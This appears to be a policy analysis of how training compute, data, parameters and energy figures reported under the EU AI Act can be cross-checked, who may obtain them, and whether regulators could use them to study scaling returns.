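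Two estimates of the same training run could differ by a factor of almost 1.9 and both be within the margin. The hardware and architecture methods differ by a smaller factor, 1.4 on average, so a provider could often choose the lower result without breaking the rule. Comparisons between one company's training runs are probably more reliable if it uses the same method every time, because its errors are then likely to go in the same direction.

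### What counts as one model

A company often pre-trains a model once and then releases several versions of it under different names. The Commission treats these versions as the same model. The model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities, even if smaller experimental runs came before it. The lifecycle includes all later development by the provider, before or after release. Separate rules apply when another company modifies the model.

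Suppose a company trains a model with 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it. It later adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning and sells the result under a new version number. The AI Office treats both versions as one model, even if their benchmark scores are very different, so the provider updates the compute figure from 2.0 × 10^25 to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The AI Office would need the documentation from before and after the update to find out how the extra 3 × 10^24 FLOP changed the model, because the latest version would contain only the total. Signatories of the Code keep earlier versions. Under the lifecycle rule, a model can also cross 10^25 FLOP through updates. Its official figure may then rise abruptly, because the provider must switch from the narrow count to the cumulative one.

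The Commission names distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate, but does not say whether a small model that a company distils from its own large one is a new model. If the small model has its own large pre-training run, it presumably has its own lifecycle. Otherwise it could share the large model's documentation.

### Can anyone check the figure?

Erben and colleagues discuss how a provider could evade the rules by reporting too little compute or by not declaring a training run at all. They suggest detecting false figures by comparing the hardware and architecture estimates with each other and with a third estimate based on electricity use. This requires little beyond information the Commission can already demand.

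Comparing the two methods' results can reveal only large misstatements. The results can differ by a factor of two even when a provider is honest, and the study treats only a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. The study reports that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a provider could misstate its compute by more than a year's growth without reaching that threshold. A provider could also escape detection by inventing numbers that are consistent with one another.

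Cloud companies could supply independent evidence, because they record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. But a developer can split its work between several cloud companies, and some developers are closely tied to the company that supplies their chips. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where the Commission would need cooperation from other governments or voluntary disclosure. Whistleblower protection, which the Act already provides, may be easier to put into practice.

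The study also proposes that regulators use a scaling law to estimate a model's compute from its benchmark results, and investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported figure. This may help to find undeclared training runs. Using it to check data for a test of returns to scale would be circular, because the method assumes the relationship that the test is supposed to measure. A model that used a better training method would also look suspicious.

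### The search for a common method

The delegated act on measurement under Article 53(5) is meant to produce "comparable and verifiable documentation", according to the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 53.5*. It could settle most of the questions above, for instance by requiring one definition for every model or two estimates for each figure.

The Commission does not appear to have adopted a common method for counting training compute. In November 2024, Euronews (2024) reported that Commission officials wanted to find a method for documenting energy use and then put it into a delegated act. That work was still going on in April 2026, when the Commission opened a consultation for a study on AI energy consumption. It accepted responses until 15 May, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). The study is meant to contribute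 to a measurement framework for the Act's energy goals. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission considers data on computational resources and hardware necessary for this framework. The same work could also produce a common method for compute, although its focus is energy.

The Commission seems to have treated enforcement procedure as more urgent. Lexis+ reported that an act on procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models was at the top of the Commission's list of priorities for 2026, and that the Commission had "de-prioritised" some other items. The Commission has since issued an implementing regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which cover model evaluations and fines, not the measurement of compute.

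There is also no clear sign that the Commission has revised the guidelines. The Commission's Danish download page, *Retningslinjer for omfanget af forpligtelser for udbydere af AI-modeller til almen brug* (2025), gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date and lists no later edition. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 18 July 2026 for guidelines on the scope of the general-purpose rules, but this is probably a mistake for 2025, since the date is exactly a year later.

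The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology makes it necessary, and it notes that the list of exclusions may change. A revision could again make new figures hard to compare with older ones. For example, if the Commission required providers to include the training of parent models, a distilled model's official compute could be much higher than its predecessor's even though the company had trained both in the same way.

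## What can be worked out by combining the figures?

Several entries on the Form depend on one another. The number of parameters and the amount of training data largely determine how much computation the training took. The amount of computation is in turn related to how many chips were used, how long they ran and how much electricity they consumed. An analyst at the AI Office can therefore calculate one entry from the others and compare the result with what the provider wrote.

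### Compute against parameters and data

An analyst can check whether the figures are consistent by using the rule that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. This means dividing the reported compute by six times the total parameters times the number of data points. The ratio should be close to 1 for a dense model that was trained on its data once and had little further training.

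For a mixture-of-experts model it can be far lower. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active for each token. The developers pre-trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives two very different results:

- with total parameters, 6 × 1.04 × 10^12 × 15.5 × 10^12 ≈ 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP
- with active parameters, 6 × 32.6 × 10^9 × 15.5 × 10^12 ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

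The lower figure is the better estimate, because the inactive parameters aren't used to process that token. If the developer entered 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP on the Form, the ratio would be about 0.031, and an analyst who assumed the model was dense might suspect the company of hiding 97% of its compute. The mistake could also affect the model's legal status, because the higher figure is almost ten times the systemic-risk threshold, while the lower one is less than a third of it.

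Even an analyst who knows that the model is a mixture of experts can't interpret the ratio with confidence, because it combines three unknowns:

reported compute ÷ (6 × total parameters × data points) ≈ a × e × s

Here a is the share of parameters active for each token, e is the number of passes over the data, and s is total training compute divided by pre-training compute. A ratio of 0.031 fits a model with 3.1% of its parameters active, one pass over the data and almost no training after pre-training. It fits equally well if 1.6% are active and there were two passes, or if 2.1% are active, there was one pass, and later training used half as much compute as pre-training.

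Knowing a typical active share would help only a little, because the share varies between models. The table's figures for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 come from *Kimi K2*. The other figures come from the model card *Kimi K3*, SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026). Kimi K2, A.X K2 and K2-Horizon come from three different developers despite their similar names.

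| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 15 billion | 6.0% |
| K2-Horizon, largest model | 379 billion | 23.6 billion | 6.2% |
| K2-Horizon, smaller mixture-of-experts model | 37.4 billion | 4.7 billion | 12.5% |

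The highest share is four times the lowest, so a guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The K2-Horizon series also includes a dense model with 34.8 billion parameters, close to the 37.4 billion total of the smaller mixture-of-experts model. The developers pre-trained both on the same 22 trillion tokens, so their parameter and data entries on the Form would be nearly the same. But the formula gives about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training compute for the dense model and 6.2 × 10^23 for the mixture-of-experts model, a sevenfold difference. According to *K2-Horizon*, the mixture-of-experts model matches the dense one or is within a few points of it on every benchmark.

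In this case, an analyst could estimate the missing active parameter count from the reported compute. Dividing 6.2 × 10^23 by six and by 22 trillion tokens gives about 4.7 billion. The calculation works when the analyst knows how many tokens the model processed and later training used little compute.

A ratio well above 1 is easier to interpret than a low one, because the active share can't exceed 100%. Such a ratio must come from repeated data, computation outside pre-training, or an error in one of the entries.

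Even dense models can deviate somewhat from 1. The second-smallest K2-Horizon model has 5.1 billion parameters, or 3.8 billion without the tables that link its vocabulary to the rest of the network. An analyst could get results a third apart depending on which number the provider entered. For the largest model in the series, the tables make a difference of less than 1%. Developers also sometimes freeze part of a model while training the rest, and Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for each frozen parameter rather than six.

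### Estimating active parameters from inference

The Form's entry for inference compute could show what share of a model's parameters is active for each token. If the provider's task were generating 100,000 tokens, Kimi K2 would need about 6.5 × 10^15 FLOP, at roughly two operations per active parameter per token. Dividing that by 200,000 (two operations for each of 100,000 tokens) gives its number of active parameters, to within rounding.

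This depends on the task, because the rule of two operations leaves out attention, the computation that relates tokens to one another. The Kimi Team calculated that doubling the number of attention heads, the components that perform this computation, would raise inference compute by 83% for texts of 128,000 tokens, so attention must already account for most of the computation at that length. If a provider had chosen such a task, the analyst could overestimate the number of active parameters several times over.

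The provider also has to state the number of input and output tokens, since processing a long prompt takes computation too. If the task were short and clearly described, the inference figure would be one of the most useful entries on the Form for understanding training.

### Repeated data

An example in the European Commission's guidelines shows how much the data entry can vary. Model G is a language model with 2.6 billion parameters. Its developer trained it on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the model processed about 10 trillion tokens in total.

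A provider asked for the "size" of the training data could honestly enter either number. The Commission estimates the training compute at 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the check gives:

| Data entry | Compute expected from one pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 × 10^10 tokens | 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP | About 160 |
| 1.0 × 10^13 tokens | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP | About 1 |

If the provider entered the smaller number, the analyst could tell that the developer had repeated the data and estimate how often. If it entered the larger one, the ratio would look normal, and the numerical fields would not show that the model was trained on only 61 billion different tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, the effects of repetition and sparsity on the ratio can also cancel out. A model with 3% of its parameters active and 33 passes over its data would have a ratio of about 1, the same as a dense model trained on all its data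 once.

Models learn less from repeated text than from new text, so both numbers matter when comparing training runs. In one experiment, the developers of Kimi K2 trained an early version of the model on encyclopedia text and then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy was 23.8% after ten passes over the original text, and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten versions rewritten by a language model.

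The two approaches should take similar amounts of training compute if the rewritten versions are about as long as the original. But a provider that counts its dataset without repeats would report about ten times as much data for the second approach, even though both started from the same text. Kimi K2's developers rewrote each collection at most twice for the actual training run, so the effect on their total was smaller.

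Most large training runs repeat only some of their data, so no single number of passes describes them. SK Telecom tracked this in detail for A.X K2. It started with a pool of about 16.2 trillion tokens and pre-trained the model on about 8.2 trillion. It also counted unique tokens for its English web data, using about 3.7 trillion of the 9.1 trillion available in the first stage and 0.2 trillion in the second.

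The pool seems the hardest number to defend entering. In the field on data processing, the provider describes how it turned "acquired data" into training data, which suggests that the total should exclude discarded text. Entering the pool anyway would cut the ratio by about half for A.X K2 and for Solar Open 2, whose developers reduced a pool of 20 trillion tokens to 10 trillion for training.

Providers may also count documents instead of tokens. Readers then cannot use the formula unless providers also give the average document length. The same problem arises if providers count images or hours of video.

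Token counts from different companies are not fully comparable because tokenisers split text differently. For example, the smallest K2-Horizon model has a smaller vocabulary than the larger ones, so it needs more tokens for the same text. This affects comparisons of how much text two models were trained on, but not a check on a single model's figures, since its compute depends on its own token count.

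### Training after pre-training

The developers of the largest K2-Horizon model pre-trained it on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained it on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text. They then used reinforcement learning and finished with 330 billion tokens of example answers and demonstrations.

Tokens from later training stages, excluding reinforcement learning, add about 15% to the pre-training compute. If a provider entered only the pre-training data but reported compute for all the stages, the reported compute would be about 15% higher than the compute calculated from the data entered. An analyst would probably not notice this gap, because it is smaller than the 30% margin the Commission allows for compute estimates.

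Reinforcement learning is harder to fit into the check because the model writes much of the text it learns from. One provider might count that text as training data, while another might count only the questions. Either way, the compute figure could include the model's attempts to answer them, so a company that used a lot of reinforcement learning might have a high ratio even if it made no mistake. The ratio would be higher still if the cumulative compute figure included the compute used to generate private synthetic data.

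Training time is not a reliable guide to how much computation each stage used. For the largest K2-Horizon model, reinforcement learning took 4.7 days and training on example answers took 8.6. But during the 4.7 days, the developers trained five specialised versions of the model in parallel and later merged them. Hardware days for each stage would be more informative, but the Form has no separate fields for them.

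### Chip utilisation from hardware days

Hardware days provide a check that doesn't depend on the number of parameters or tokens. Dividing the reported compute by the amount of computation the chips could have done in that time at peak speed gives their utilisation.

The sample entries on the Form can serve as an exercise. They are illustrations for separate fields, and nothing suggests that they describe a real model or even the same imaginary one. One sample lists 4 × 10^5 days on A100 chips and 2 × 10^5 days on H100 chips, and another gives 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. With the peak speeds that the Commission uses in its guidelines, 300 trillion FLOP per second for the A100 and 989 trillion for the H100, the calculation is:

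| Chip | Hardware days | Maximum computation |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4 × 10^5 | 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP |
| H100 | 2 × 10^5 | 1.71 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Total | 6 × 10^5 | 2.75 × 10^25 FLOP |

Dividing 2.4 × 10^25 by 2.75 × 10^25 gives a utilisation of about 87%, far above the usual 20% to 60%. A real provider with these entries would need to explain why the figure is so high.

Rounding alone would not explain the high utilisation. Hardware days need to be reported to only one significant figure, so the true numbers could be as high as 4.5 × 10^5 and 2.5 × 10^5. Utilisation would then still be above 70%. At the low end of the rounding range, it would exceed 100%, which is impossible.

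There could be an innocent explanation. If the H100 chips used 8-bit numbers, their peak speed would be about twice as high and overall utilisation would fall to about 54%. The provider might also have counted hardware days only for the main training run but included other work in its compute figure. An analyst would have to ask the provider which number format it used and whether both entries cover the same period.

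For A.X K2, SK Telecom planned to run pre-training on 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days, or 35,840 hardware days. Its 33 billion active parameters and 8.2 trillion tokens imply about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Each chip would therefore have averaged around 520 trillion FLOP per second, slightly more than half the peak speed of an H100. That is plausible for the B200, a newer and faster chip, although the actual training time may have differed from the plan.

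If the analyst used all 688 billion parameters instead, each chip would have needed to average about 11,000 trillion FLOP per second. That is more than ten times the peak of an H100 and far more than a B200 could sustain in training. An analyst can therefore use hardware days to detect a calculation that wrongly treats a mixture-of-experts model as dense, even without knowing the number of active parameters.

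Dividing hardware days by wall-clock days also gives the average number of chips in use. With the Form's sample figure of 90 wall-clock days, the hardware days above would mean about 4,400 A100s and 2,200 H100s. The AI Office could compare such numbers with what the company or its cloud supplier has said about its data centres.

### Converting energy into compute

Energy can provide another estimate of chip use. The Commission's Model H took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. Assuming that each chip drew 700 watts on average, which is roughly its maximum in a server, the electricity for the chips alone was

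370,000 hours × 0.7 kilowatts ≈ 259,000 kilowatt-hours, or about 260 MWh.

Cooling, networking and the other parts of the servers add to this. If they added 30%, the total would be about 340 MWh. The chips may draw less than their maximum power, which would lower both figures.

An analyst can reverse the calculation to estimate compute from energy. If a provider reports 260 MWh and the analyst assumes this covers only the chips, the estimate at 50% utilisation is about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If the 260 MWh also covers cooling and other equipment, and these added 30% to the chips' electricity use, the chips used only 200 MWh and the estimate falls to 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

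The conversion also depends on the type of chip. If the provider had used A100s drawing 400 watts each, the same 260 MWh at the same utilisation would correspond to only about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The AI Office can look up the chip type in the entry for hardware days. National regulators don't receive that entry, although they may find the chip type in the provider's description of how it measured energy use. Since they see compute only to the nearest order of magnitude, a careful conversion from energy might give them a more precise figure than the compute field.

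Number formats can make the conversion much less reliable, because simpler operations use less energy but count the same towards compute. Erben and colleagues cite figures for BitNet, a design in which each parameter takes one bit. An addition and a multiplication together used 0.20 picojoules in BitNet, compared with 7.66 in a model using 16-bit numbers, about 38 times as much. BitNet is an extreme case, and these figures leave out the energy used to move data. Still, an analyst who assumed the same energy per operation for models with different number formats could misjudge their compute.

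For these reasons, energy is mainly useful for detecting large errors. The Form's sample entries, which were not meant to match, are 100 MWh of energy and 2 × 10^5 H100 days. At 700 watts, those chips alone would use about 3,400 MWh. A discrepancy of that size in a real document would be easy to spot.

### When the energy figure is itself an estimate

The check becomes circular if the provider calculated its energy consumption from its computational resources, as Annex XI allows when the consumption is unknown. Suppose the provider of Model H claimed only 185,000 chip-hours, half the true number. It would report about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP and 130 MWh, both calculated from those chip-hours. The two figures would agree even though both were half their correct values.

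An energy figure adds independent evidence only if it comes from electricity meters or from power sensors in the servers. The AI Office can tell from the description of the method whether the provider measured or estimated the energy, but the description does not have to include the original readings.

Erben and colleagues note that checking compute against energy use requires sufficiently detailed energy data. A single total for all stages of training and all types of chip is hardly detailed enough. Annex XI does not require energy use to be broken down, although *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, describes the duty as including "a breakdown of the energy consumption".

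Providers also decide whether to count the energy used for cooling. White & Case point out that energy consumption can contribute to a model being classified as a systemic-risk model, which gives companies an incentive to keep consumption low. The same incentive could lead them to leave out as much energy use as they can justify.

Rules for data centres could help in estimating the missing overhead. Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, a site that uses more than 85 terajoules a year on average, or about 23,600 MWh, must have an energy management system. Germany has also set requirements for power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to the energy used by its computers. If a provider trained its model at such a site, the operator's records could show how much to add for cooling. They would not show how much of the site's electricity went into one model,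 and they would not help with a model trained outside the EU.

The planned standards might eventually define the boundary, but the Commission's first progress report on standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models is not due until August 2028, according to White & Case. The Commission may recommend binding measures in that report.

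## Who holds the figures, and who may see them?

All of these checks require a completed Form, and by default only the provider has one. The Commission receives a few figures without asking, mostly about systemic-risk models.

| Record | Who keeps it | How the Commission gets it | What it contains on scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Form | Provider | By requesting it | Parameters, data, training time, compute and energy |
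| Earlier versions of the Form | Provider, for ten years after the model's release | By requesting those versions | The same figures before an update |
| Notification of a model above 10^25 FLOP | Commission | The provider must send it within two weeks | Estimated compute and the method |
| Arguments against systemic-risk status | Commission | The provider may send them with the notification | Benchmark results or forecasts, and possibly parameters and data |
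| Model Report | Provider and AI Office | Signatories of the Code send it around the time of release | Training method and evaluation results |
| Evaluation records under Section 2 of Annex XI | Provider | By requesting them | Tests, metrics and results |

### The provider's copy

Signatories of the Code keep the documentation as evidence of compliance and protect it from unintended alterations. According to AGORA's copy of the transparency chapter, they also publish contact details so that the AI Office and downstream providers can send requests. Article 54 of the Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years. A second copy of the figures for an American or Chinese model should therefore exist in Europe, but the AI Office still has to ask for it.

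Signatories have agreed to answer requests with information "in its most up-to-date form", so the AI Office would have to ask specifically for an earlier version to see how an update changed the figures.

The AI Office requests information from the Form on behalf of national regulators only when they strictly need it for their own supervision, for instance to check a high-risk system built on another company's model. A regulator examining recruitment software would struggle to justify asking how much energy was used to train three generations of a model.

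Downstream providers can request information beyond their part of the Form, but only if they need it to integrate the model or comply with the Act. Such information would rarely include training compute. Signatories normally have to answer within 14 days. According to the European Commission, downstream providers can also complain about a provider's technical documentation, even though they never see most of it.

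### What the Commission receives unasked

The notification required by Article 52 is the most dependable source of compute figures for large models. The European Commission expects providers to estimate cumulative training compute before the main pre-training run starts, because they have to reserve chips in advance. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission. The notification must include the compute figure and the method used to estimate it, but not the number of parameters, the amount of data or the energy consumption.

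The notified figure may therefore be only a plan. Suppose a company expects to use 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, notifies the Commission and then stops training early at 1.6 × 10^25. The Form should show the lower figure, but the guidelines' notification rules do not mention corrections. A trend line based only on notifications could mix planned and completed training runs.

A provider that disputes its model's status may send the Commission much more information. The Commission asks about the model's capabilities, including achieved or forecast benchmark results, which may be based on scaling analyses. It also strongly advises the provider to include other relevant details, such as the architecture, the number of parameters, the number of training examples and the training techniques. Together with the notified compute, this information would give the Commission the main inputs and the results for one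 model.

However, the provider has a reason to make its model look weak. It usually has to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, even though it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. A study based on these files would therefore include too many models that performed poorly for their compute. Some of the results would also be forecasts from a scaling law, and those can't be used as evidence for the same law.

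Signatories with systemic-risk models also send the AI Office a Model Report under the Code's safety and security chapter, normally by the time they release the model. The report describes how they developed the model, including the training method and data, and how they assessed and reduced its risks. It also includes their evaluation results, which are not part of the Form.

In the Model Report, signatories should describe developments that could change the risks from AI more widely. The chapter's examples include scaling laws that suggest new ways of improving capabilities. A company that had found that capabilities improve predictably with reinforcement learning compute might have to report it. But the chapter does not prescribe fields for compute, tokens or energy, so an analyst would still need the Form for those numbers.

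The AI Office may have received other figures informally. It has held technical compliance dialogues with providers of the most advanced models since August 2025, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and uses its formal powers when the talks are not enough. It says it has received information from providers but does not say whether this included training figures.

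Before August 2026, providers cooperated unevenly with the Commission, at least on access to the models themselves. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not yet led to a similar offer.

### The list of systemic-risk models

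Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission has published one. Its page on the article links to the guidelines but not to a list.

Outsiders could learn little about scaling from such a list. They could infer that most of the models on it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but the Act does not require the list to show how much more. A few might have taken less, because the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

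### Formal powers and fines

The AI Office can obtain everything else through a request for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and list the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before sending a request. A provider can have its lawyers answer but remains responsible for what they submit.

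According to Mondaq, the maximum fine under Article 101 also applies to companies that ignore a request or obstruct an evaluation. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be 3%, or €600 million. This should discourage companies from inventing figures. It is less likely to deter them from reporting a figure at the convenient end of the 30% margin, because they could defend it as an honest estimate.

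The AI Office can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then request access through an API (a software connection to the model) or other technical means, including source code.

The AI Office could get comparable performance scores for a scaling study if it evaluated several companies' models with the same tests, and source code might show how many parameters are active for each token. But it can evaluate a model only to assess compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks in a systemic-risk model, so it could not run an evaluation just to complete a dataset.

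The AI Office also needs staff to use these powers. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Those 40 employees would presumably have to fit any study of scaling around their supervisory work.

### Confidentiality

The European Commission has promised to keep the information it obtains confidential, as Article 78 requires. The article protects intellectual property, trade secrets and other confidential business information, as well as public safety and security. Unpublished compute and data figures would probably be covered, since competitors could use them to estimate a company's costs or imitate its training methods. AI Office staff could compare companies' figures internally but would therefore have little freedom to publish them.

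Article 78 also allows authorities to request only the data that is strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers. They must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. The Commission therefore can't simply keep every Form it receives to build a historical series. To compare figures over many years, it might have to rely on the providers' own archives.

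### What the scientific panel can obtain

The Act also sets up a scientific panel of independent experts, who can warn the Commission about models that may pose systemic risks. The panel has 60 members, according to Arab 48. Members cannot demand figures from a company, but they can ask the AI Office to arrange a request.

The European Commission's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance* (2025), part of the regulation on the panel, describes the procedure:

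1. The rapporteur, the member responsible for a particular task, explains why the panel needs the information. At least a third of the members must support the request, which means 20 if the panel has 60.
2. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It can refuse if it foresees risks to data security or confidentiality.
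3. If it agrees, it prepares a request for information, which the Commission sends to the provider.
4. The rapporteur and the members contributing to the task receive access through a secure system. They must first declare that they will use the information only for the stated purpose.

The other panel members do not see the information. A rapporteur who also studied scaling laws at a university could not use the figures in that research.

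### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers and dealt with the AI Office before enforcement began, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, but Mondaq gives 29 August.

The later date can't be right for all the requests, because Borak (2026) reported on them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, posted about them on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, which may explain the confusion.

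Virkkunen described the contents to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. There were two sets of questions:

- **Safety and security.** The Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, and how they protect their physical infrastructure. It also asked about access for external evaluators, the handling of outside safety recommendations, and the monitoring of models after release.
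- **Copyright and transparency.** The Commission contacted companies that had not published the required summary of training content or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

Some providers received no safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

Sources also disagree about the number of recipients. Euractiv and Mondaq report that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions alone. But in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*, Virkkunen says about 10 companies received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright and training data. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report, gives a total of more than 30 for all the requests. Virkkunen's round numbers fit that total, so Euractiv and Mondaq may have mistaken it for the number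 of companies asked about copyright.

The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Virkkunen later confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies, and cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* also names OpenAI and Anthropic.

No public source shows that the AI Office asked for compute, data size, energy or parameter figures. A Commission spokesman told The Star that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. The closest descriptions are Borak's, which mentions questions about how companies train their models, and TVN24's, which mentions questions about the data they used. Since the data questions were about copyright, they probably concerned the data's content and sources more than the number of tokens.

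The AI Office may still have asked for some of the figures. Mätzler writes that the requests show the AI Office expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose and systemic-risk models, and to have drafted the necessary documentation. A provider normally needs a compute estimate for that check, but the AI Office could have asked only whether the provider had done the check, and not for the estimate itself.

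According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq reports that a company does not have to answer a simple request from the AI Office about an AI system, but can be fined for a false answer. For models, however, the provider "shall supply the information requested" under Article 91. In practice, Euractiv reports, the Commission can follow an unanswered request with another, after which a fine becomes possible.

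On 11 October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies. The requests did not mean that any company had broken the rules. The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a finding of non-compliance by early December.

Meanwhile, the AI Office has begun to explore another way to get information from inside companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from 27 November, announces an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations. Independent evaluators would work inside a company for an extended period, with access similar to an employee's.

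The workshop's questions include whether evaluators should have access to training data and advance notice of new training methods, and what they should be allowed to publish. Evaluators with this access could learn far more about a training run than the Form records. But their task would be to assess systemic risks, and the workshop is only meant to gather expert views.

### Could the AI Office ask for the figures to study scaling?

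The Act does not mention research into returns to scale, so the AI Office would have to connect such a study to one of the Commission's tasks. The most promising one is keeping the compute threshold up to date. Article 51(3) provides for changes to the threshold, and for new benchmarks, when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make them necessary. The European Commission says the aim is for the thresholds to "continue to reflect the state of the art".

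To do this properly, the Commission needs to know how capabilities relate to compute and how that relationship changes. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance each year. Two years later, a company could match the performance of a model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP with only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

The opposite problem arises if leading companies scale up so much that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is no longer among the most advanced. To find out which problem is more serious, the Commission would need compute figures and test results for models of different ages and sizes, including some below the threshold. A study of returns to scale would use much the same data.

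The Commission also has to judge arguments from providers that contest their model's status. It considers how well compute indicates that the model is among the most advanced, and it may receive benchmark forecasts based on scaling analyses. To assess those forecasts, it needs some idea of what other companies achieved with similar amounts of compute.

Article 91 of the AI Act may not let the Commission request the Form in order to revise the compute threshold. It allows the Commission to request a provider's documentation, "or any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The reference to compliance might apply only to the additional information, in which case the Commission could request the Form for other tasks too. But if it also applies to the documentation, revising the threshold is a doubtful reason for a request, because a provider that had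 followed every rule could still receive one.

A request on behalf of the scientific panel could avoid this problem, because it has to serve the panel's tasks but doesn't have to concern a provider's compliance. The panel has good reason to ask whether compute still identifies the most capable models, since its warnings can lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk. The request would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

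The strict necessity requirement is harder to avoid. In AGORA's copy of the transparency chapter, the AI Office's own requests need only be "necessary", while those it makes for national regulators must be strictly necessary. But the Form's instructions and Article 78 limit the AI Office's own requests to strictly necessary items too. A provider could therefore object that the Commission can revise the threshold with less intrusive information. In 2025, before the Commission could compel any provider to hand over its Form, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. The Commission also has the notifications, published estimates and whatever providers have shared voluntarily.

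The Commission could reply that those sources are too incomplete. Notifications cover only large models and include neither parameters nor data, and outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more. But the Commission would still have to justify each item it requests and each model it requests it for. Compute and evaluation results are obviously relevant to the threshold. The Commission could also defend asking for the number of parameters and the amount of data, because it must consider both when it designates a model. A request for energy consumption would be hard to justify if the compute figure were reliable, and so would a request for the complete Forms of dozens of small models.

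A limited study to revise the threshold therefore seems permissible, particularly if the panel requests it. A general investigation into whether scaling is slowing down probably isn't, because the Commission wouldn't need the answer for any decision it has to make, even if researchers and investors might find it interesting. Using figures the AI Office had already obtained for a compliance check would avoid a new request, but the analysis would have to stay close to the purpose of that check.

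## What would a test of returns to scale need?

Even if the AI Office had obtained completed Forms from several companies, it would have to decide which claim to test, because people who argue that scaling has hit a wall may mean any of four things.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Training inputs have stopped growing | Compute, parameters and data for the largest models of successive years |
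| Loss falls less than the scaling law predicts | Those inputs, each model's loss on the same text, and a curve fitted to smaller models trained the same way |
| Lower loss no longer brings more useful ability | Loss and task results for the same models, tested under the same conditions |
| The gains no longer justify their cost | What each model cost to train and run, and what its abilities are worth to users |

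Any of these can be true while the others are false. A company that can't buy enough chips may stop enlarging its training runs even though a larger run would have lowered the loss as predicted. Loss may also keep following the curve long after further training has become a poor investment.

Only the claim about inputs can be tested without measuring how good the models are. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. That figure would be the same however much or little the extra compute had improved the models.

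Whether the gains justify their cost depends on prices, revenue and how heavily people use the model, as well as on technical results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train some small models on far more data than would give the lowest loss for the compute, because a small model is cheaper to run. Such a model looks wasteful if only training is counted.

### The 2022 scaling law

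Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

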